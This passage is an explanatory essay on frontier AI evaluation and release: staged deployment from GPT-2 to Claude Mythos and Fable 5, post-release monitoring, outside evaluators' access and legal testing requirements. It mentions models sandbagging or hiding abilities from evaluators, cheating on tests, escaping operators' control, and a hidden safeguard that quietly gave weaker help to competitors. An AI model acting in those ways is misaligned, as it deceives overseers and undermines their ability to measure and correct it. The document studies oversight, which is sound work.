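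Goemans and colleagues do not claim that a safety case guarantees safety. They argue that developers already rely on inability arguments, and that writing one down lets other people find its weak claims. In the water company example, a critic could ask why the developer chose 40%, or why it ignored experienced hackers. Someone who saw only a score of 12% would not think to ask either question. This reply is a persuasive reason to write safety cases, but it doesn't show that a developer can make a successful one.

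The disagreement is narrower when the model is hosted and the attacker is an amateur, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs if the weights stay secure. Their objections are much stronger against claims that a model could not help a state or escape its operators' control. The dispute over whether evaluators can show that a model lacks an ability has become less important for cyberattacks by the strongest models, which have already proved capable of doing the damage. It matters more for new biological weapons, where Anthropic still relies on a judgement that its model lacks the ability.

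## Releasing the system in stages

A developer that judges its model safe enough to use can still choose a staged deployment, in which a small group uses the model first and the developer widens access if the results are good. This limits how many people can misuse the model in the early stages, and it lets the developer see how the model behaves when real users do things that testers did not think of.

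### The release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the approach well known with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company feared people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November.

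OpenAI used the time between releases to study the risks. Researchers at four institutions had early access under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One group examined how extremists might use the model, and another examined how easily its text deceived people. In May, OpenAI published samples from all four versions so that others could build detectors before it released the largest version.

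OpenAI watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misuse, but they showed little technical understanding and very few had explicit plans. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted most of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

This is weak evidence that staging prevented harm, because GPT-2 may never have been very useful for the purposes OpenAI feared. Solaiman and colleagues note that getting consistently convincing messages from a language model still took a lot of human oversight. OpenAI also could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, although it considered well-resourced groups the most likely to misuse the model. Students had independently reproduced GPT-2, and one group had published its copy. OpenAI accepted that withholding the model would no longer stop a motivated person from getting something similar.

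OpenAI could not undo any of its GPT-2 releases because it published the weights each time. Developers of the strongest closed models now keep the weights private and gradually let more people use the same model, which is easier to reverse as long as nobody steals the weights. Stability AI tried to combine the two approaches in 2022 by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

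### What each stage can show

Developers divide the process differently, but five stages are common:

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still reverse | What it should show before going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves on long, real tasks with company tools | Access, but not actions the model has taken or research it has sped up | Complete tests for dangerous abilities, an explanation for any serious failure, and a working way to stop every copy |
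| Selected testers | Weaknesses that skilled outsiders find in days or weeks | Access, but not what testers have learned | Repairs that survive a second attack, and a sound way to vet the next group |
| Vetted organisations | What specialists can do with the model and their own tools | Access for one organisation at a time, but not code or information it has already obtained | Safeguards that hold against people trying to defeat them, and progress by defenders in fixing weaknesses |
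| General access with safeguards | Rare failures, new kinds of misuse, and how often safeguards obstruct legitimate work | The whole service or one feature, at a growing cost to customers who rely on it | Little successful misuse, and monitoring good enough to support that claim |
| Wider permissions | What changes when a user has fewer safeguards or an agent has more freedom | The added permission, but not its effects so far | A new test with each further permission switched on |

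A model doesn't have to reach the last stage, and a developer may keep different groups at different stages indefinitely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that stages have no standard length, and that serious research into a system's effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer should therefore decide what evidence it needs before moving to the next stage. A month without reported problems is weak evidence if only a few people used the model or nobody was looking for problems.

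Suppose a dangerous failure occurs in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have a 1% chance of seeing it, and vetted organisations that hold a million have a 63% chance. After general release, 100 million conversations would almost certainly reveal the failure, but it would also happen about 100 times. Early stages are good at finding common problems and those that experts can provoke. Developers mostly learn about rare problems from the conversations in which they cause harm, so they need to be able to limit the damage from each one.

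### Internal use is already a deployment

A model that only employees can use may still have access to private code, passwords and large amounts of computing power. Staff may also give a new model wide permissions quickly because they want its help with their work. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident was never meant for release. A developer should therefore assess the risks before internal use begins, and start with a few users and limited permissions.

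Internal use can also speed up the development of more dangerous models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. In passages quoted in Eli Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei says companies should assess each new frontier model when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. He says they should then wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

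Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. During the wait, staff can use the new model for other work, but not for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Since METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, 14 days may be enough to discover a problem but leaves little time to fix it. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

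Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. The group has estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones if developers kept to them throughout a period of rapid AI self-improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to make a similar estimate for superintelligence:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
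|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures are very uncertain and depend on the group's assumptions about how AI will speed up research.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because other research continues while the training run waits.

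ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. An estimate of lost time does not include this benefit, and the number of fixes is a poor measure of it because one serious flaw that staff missed could matter more than thousands of minor ones they fixed.

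Critics doubt that either measure is enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants development to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once rapid self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits would delay progress by at most 12 weeks. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

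A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was going to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Answering this would require the training schedule from before the decision.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was concerned that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year (Fortune, 2026). Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

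The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* says the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards first. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

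At this stage, Anthropic learned that the model found serious flaws faster than people could check, report and repair them. A laboratory test could not have produced this evidence. The number of flaws discovered is therefore a misleading measure of the programme's success. It would be better to count the repairs that users have installed, since a known flaw leaves software open to attack until it is fixed.

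Vetting may not have kept unapproved users out. According to the technology site VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" within days of its launch. A developer can cut off an intruder who has only used its service, but not one who has copied the weights. Developers should also watch vetted accounts closely, because these have the fewest restrictions and are the most valuable to steal.

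### Claude Fable 5 and general access

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic described it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. On the same day, the company also launched Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

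Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers requests to Fable 5 that involve certain subjects, including some in cybersecurity and biology. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that users see a message when this happens. The arrangement protects people only if the system recognises dangerous requests and Opus 4.8 is safe enough to answer them. Anthropic could not argue that Fable 5 lacked dangerous abilities, because anyone who got past the safeguards would be using essentially the same model as the vetted partners.

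A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did, so outsiders had good reason to ask what had changed. A developer in this position should publish how long experts spent attacking the new safeguards, what they obtained, and how that compares with the standard it had set beforehand.

The safeguards also affected legitimate users. Anthropic said that at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026), and acknowledged that some harmless requests would be blocked at first. If the other 5% all involved Opus 4.8, that would be 50,000 out of every million sessions. If one session in 10,000 was malicious and the system caught them all, only 100 of those 50,000 sessions would be malicious, and the other 49,900 would belong to legitimate users. A weaker answer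 is less of a nuisance than no answer, which makes it easier for a developer to set the filters cautiously.

The blogger drkpxl writes in *Claude Fable 5* that one hidden set of safeguards made the model give less effective help to people building competing language models. After researchers objected, Anthropic began openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8. Before this change, an outsider testing the public model's ability to do AI research might have recorded a low score without knowing why.

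Anthropic kept both levels of access when it updated the models. By September, Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also planned to give some biomedical researchers a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones. This is a sensible way to widen permissions, since a vaccine researcher doesn't need help with hacking. In November, Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models.

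### Monitoring after release

After release, a developer can look for accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters, reword refused requests or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. It can also look for its model's output in the outside world, for example in malicious code that victims have recovered. OpenAI did a little of this for GPT-2 by reading forums. The developer of a hosted model can also examine users' requests.

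To do this, the developer has to keep records. Anthropic decided to keep business customers' data from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, to help it deal with malicious activity. If it kept nothing longer, an investigator who discovered a three-month attack just as it ended would have records of only its last 30 days. Keeping records longer would help the investigation but expose more private data to theft or misuse. By September, Anthropic was offering businesses new safeguards that it said could protect their data as effectively as keeping no records, while still allowing it to police misuse.

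The developer should retest the model ahead of schedule after discoveries such as a scaffold that sharply improves the model's score, a newly published jailbreak, or a specialist tool that lets the model complete a step it used to fail. The developer should also retest before adding internet access, longer runs or fine-tuning. How people use a model can matter too, even if its abilities stay the same. Anthropic ties some of its required safeguards to usage thresholds as well as capability thresholds.

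The developer also needs to be able to withdraw access quickly for one account, one feature or every user. Developers can cut off access to hosted models on a large scale. Anthropic reported that after the June launch, the US government used export controls to order a complete shutdown of access to both new models. The company said it was working to restore access. A developer should plan for such a shutdown, since a hospital or power company that depends on the model may need a replacement at once. Withdrawing the model also doesn't remove the exploits and instructions that people have already obtained from it.

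### Objections to staged release

Staging gives the developer and its chosen partners power that others lack. Several of Glasswing's launch partners were among the world's largest companies, and they could use a stronger model than their smaller competitors. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that the developer would shut them out for publishing unflattering results. Such a board could make the choice of partners fairer, but the developer's own staff would keep the advantage of having the model first.

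Restricted access also leaves many defenders without the best tools. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even after the June expansion, Glasswing had only about 200 partners, or at most one for every 1,000 that might need access. Anthropic can reply that it chose partners whose software many others use, so one repair may protect millions of people. It also offered a security product based on its public models. These measures are reasonable for widely used software, but they do little for an organisation whose custom-built systems no partner will examine.

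Some critics see restricted releases partly as publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI, compares Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview with OpenAI's about GPT-2. The companies' methods were similar, but Anthropic had better evidence of danger. The partners had found thousands of serious flaws by June, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. OpenAI had found almost no misuse of GPT-2.

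A restricted release may only postpone the harm. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards. By late 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 in some of AISI's cyber tests.

A delay can still prevent harm if defenders use it to repair flaws. Suppose attackers will get an equally capable model eight months after the restricted release begins, and defenders repair 5% of the remaining serious flaws each month. By then they will have repaired about 34%, compared with none if everyone had gained access on the first day. If they repair only 1% a month, the figure falls to about 8%. Anthropic has said that it wants to shift its support from finding flaws to getting repairs made and installed, the work that would benefit most from the delay.

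## How outsiders can check an evaluation

Most people who rely on an evaluation of a frontier model cannot repeat it because they lack the helpful-only version, the test questions and the transcripts. The developer also chooses which results to publish. Readers can still examine the published account critically, and outside evaluators with better access can check parts of it.

### Questions to ask about a published evaluation

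| Question | Why it matters | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the evaluators test? | The released model may be stronger than an earlier checkpoint | The checkpoint's date and any later changes that could affect the result |
| Which safeguards were off? | Refusals and filters can hide an ability | Separate scores with the safeguards on and off |
| How hard did the evaluators try to draw out the model's ability? | A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak | The tools, token budget and days of work, and how much the last round of work raised the score |
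| How many attempts did the model get? | An attacker may be able to try many times | The number of runs, and the success rate on each task for one attempt and for many |
| What result would have changed the decision? | Without one, a company can call any score reassuring | A figure chosen before the test, with the reason for it |
| What did the evaluators leave out? | The missing threat or run may be the important one | A list of untested threats, excluded runs and redactions |

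Companies often leave the fifth question unanswered. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 45% of a set of hacking tasks and concludes that the model is safe. A reader cannot tell whether the developer thinks danger begins at 50% or at 90%, or whether it would also have called the model safe at 70%.

Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave scores that often looked strong, then concluded that the companies' models were not too dangerous without explaining why. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. OpenAI never said what score would be sufficient. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 generally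 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks, although the older model had already succeeded on two of them.

Stein-Perlman also criticised weak elicitation, citing Meta's cyber tests and the conflicting RE-Bench scores. These criticisms did not prove that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, and that Meta's model lacked dangerous cyber abilities. The objection was that readers could not tell whether the evidence justified a conclusion or the conclusion was right only by luck.

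### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues found a related gap in reports on models from around 2024. Google described only tests of Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place. Anthropic described only tests of "low-refusal" versions of its models and did not define the term. OpenAI published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, perhaps because they could not get versions without them.

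In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) compared four models on chemistry to show what readers lose. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have made the two models look equally risky. If the study had tested only refusals, o1 would have looked as risky as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored only 45% on the knowledge questions. That difference in knowledge would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights and trained the models to stop refusing. The researchers chose their cut-offs arbitrarily,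 so the study is a demonstration rather than a safety assessment.

Bowen and colleagues accept that companies may have to withhold details that could help attackers. In that case, they want companies to publish at least whether a model crossed a threshold set in advance, and to give the full methods and results to government bodies.

Outside evaluators now get better versions of models to test. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought for an evaluation published in June (METR, 2026). METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which readers could not have learned from the score alone.

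### Applying the questions to a 2026 risk report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and some non-public material.

Anthropic clearly answered the question about versions. The question about safeguards matters less here because Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and their ordinary research rarely involves requests a model would refuse. But a survey of current use cannot show what the model could do with better tools.

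The number of respondents matters in a survey just as the number of attempts matters in a test. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey had too small a sample and answer options that were too coarse, and that its framing needed to change. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Suppose 15 people answered "no" and a sixteenth left the question blank. At 95% confidence, the true share of staff who would say "yes" could be as high as 17% if the blank counts as a "no", or 26% if the sixteenth person would have said "yes".

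METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, so even a worrying result would have been a weak reason to change the decision. Anthropic had also left out the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it. Nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold because of its rate of progress.

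METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them but recommended that people read the original.

### Whether company reports improved in 2026

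Anthropic's reports have become more revealing. Its second Risk Report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes being sceptical of these reports at first but finding a lot of new information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's biology safeguards, which ended in April 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate document on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

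More disclosure does not always mean stronger evidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had become saturated. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

The August report also understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Publicly, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

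Anthropic has a partial defence, because it also wrote privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the measurements are too uncertain to establish whether the figure is above or below two. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's later estimate, based on benchmark scores, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

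METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even a careful reader of the public version of Anthropic's report could not have discovered this. Most of these examples come from Anthropic, which invites such reviews, so they are weak evidence about companies that don't.

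### How access affects missed dangers and false alarms

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that better access for outside evaluators reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. They propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
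| AL1, "black-box" | Query it, including versions without refusals or filters, and read its chain of thought | The system prompt, the safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune it and see the probability of each token | Also how the developer ran its own tests, and the model's settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also examine and alter its internal activity | Also full internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

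Evaluators with AL1 access can often tell a refusal from a real inability by reading the model's reasoning. With AL2 access, they can also fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities. They need fewer samples to measure rare behaviour, because they can use token probabilities to estimate the chance of a specific answer. AL3 access helps them look for sandbagging in the model's internal activity.

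Extra time helps evaluators avoid both false alarms and missed dangers, because they can repeat tests and fix faulty ones. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 30% of attempts. With only 20 attempts, a harmless model with a true success rate of 20% would reach that threshold about 20% of the time, and a dangerous one with a true rate of 40% would fall short about 13% of the time. With 100 attempts, both error rates fall to between 1% and 2%. More attempts would not correct a bad scaffold, so evaluators also need time to improve their methods.

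Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far below even the AL1 standard. Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a version without safeguards, and long tests take up staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site work, and that AL2 is already feasible. When they wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

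### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. An evaluator inside the company can start before the model is finished, and also examine the company's monitoring and how it responds to warnings.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's publications. It can require some redactions, however, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

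The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
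| Staff and time | Six people, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, for 11 weeks on the first assessment | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, and selected alignment tests and transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
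| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, but Apollo must confirm what employees say independently or get OpenAI's formal attestation | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three evaluators can tell the public if redactions affected their conclusions. In November, METR used this right to disclose how heavily Anthropic had redacted its assessment of the company's speedup.

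A company's rights to block or redact a review poorly predict how much it will remove. Under older terms, Anthropic could have blocked or redacted any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. When METR had much deeper access, it saw more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

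OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls far short but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study. METR, for example, can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

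*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company has underestimated a risk.

Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work, though the companies provide computing or free use of their models. Other things can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

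METR's criticism of both Risk Reports is good evidence that it will contradict Anthropic in public. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It works inside Anthropic by invitation, without the legal powers of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators. A company could decline to renew the access of an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed legal requirements for testing. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice as one way to show they comply.

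The code asks signatories to guard against weak elicitation and sandbagging and to test whether people can get around their safeguards. It also asks them to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It doesn't define "appropriate", but it treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think signatories probably also have to provide the model's chain of thought and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, but they acknowledge the code is open to interpretation. Signatories send their full model reports to the Commission's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

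California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. The law sets no minimum standard for elicitation and does not require an outside test.

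In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules. The company said its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, remained the foundation of its approach.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Starting in January 2027, the agreed version will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither state requires developers to publish how many attempts a model had at each task, or what score would have changed their decision. Readers still depend on companies to volunteer this information or on outside evaluators to get it released.
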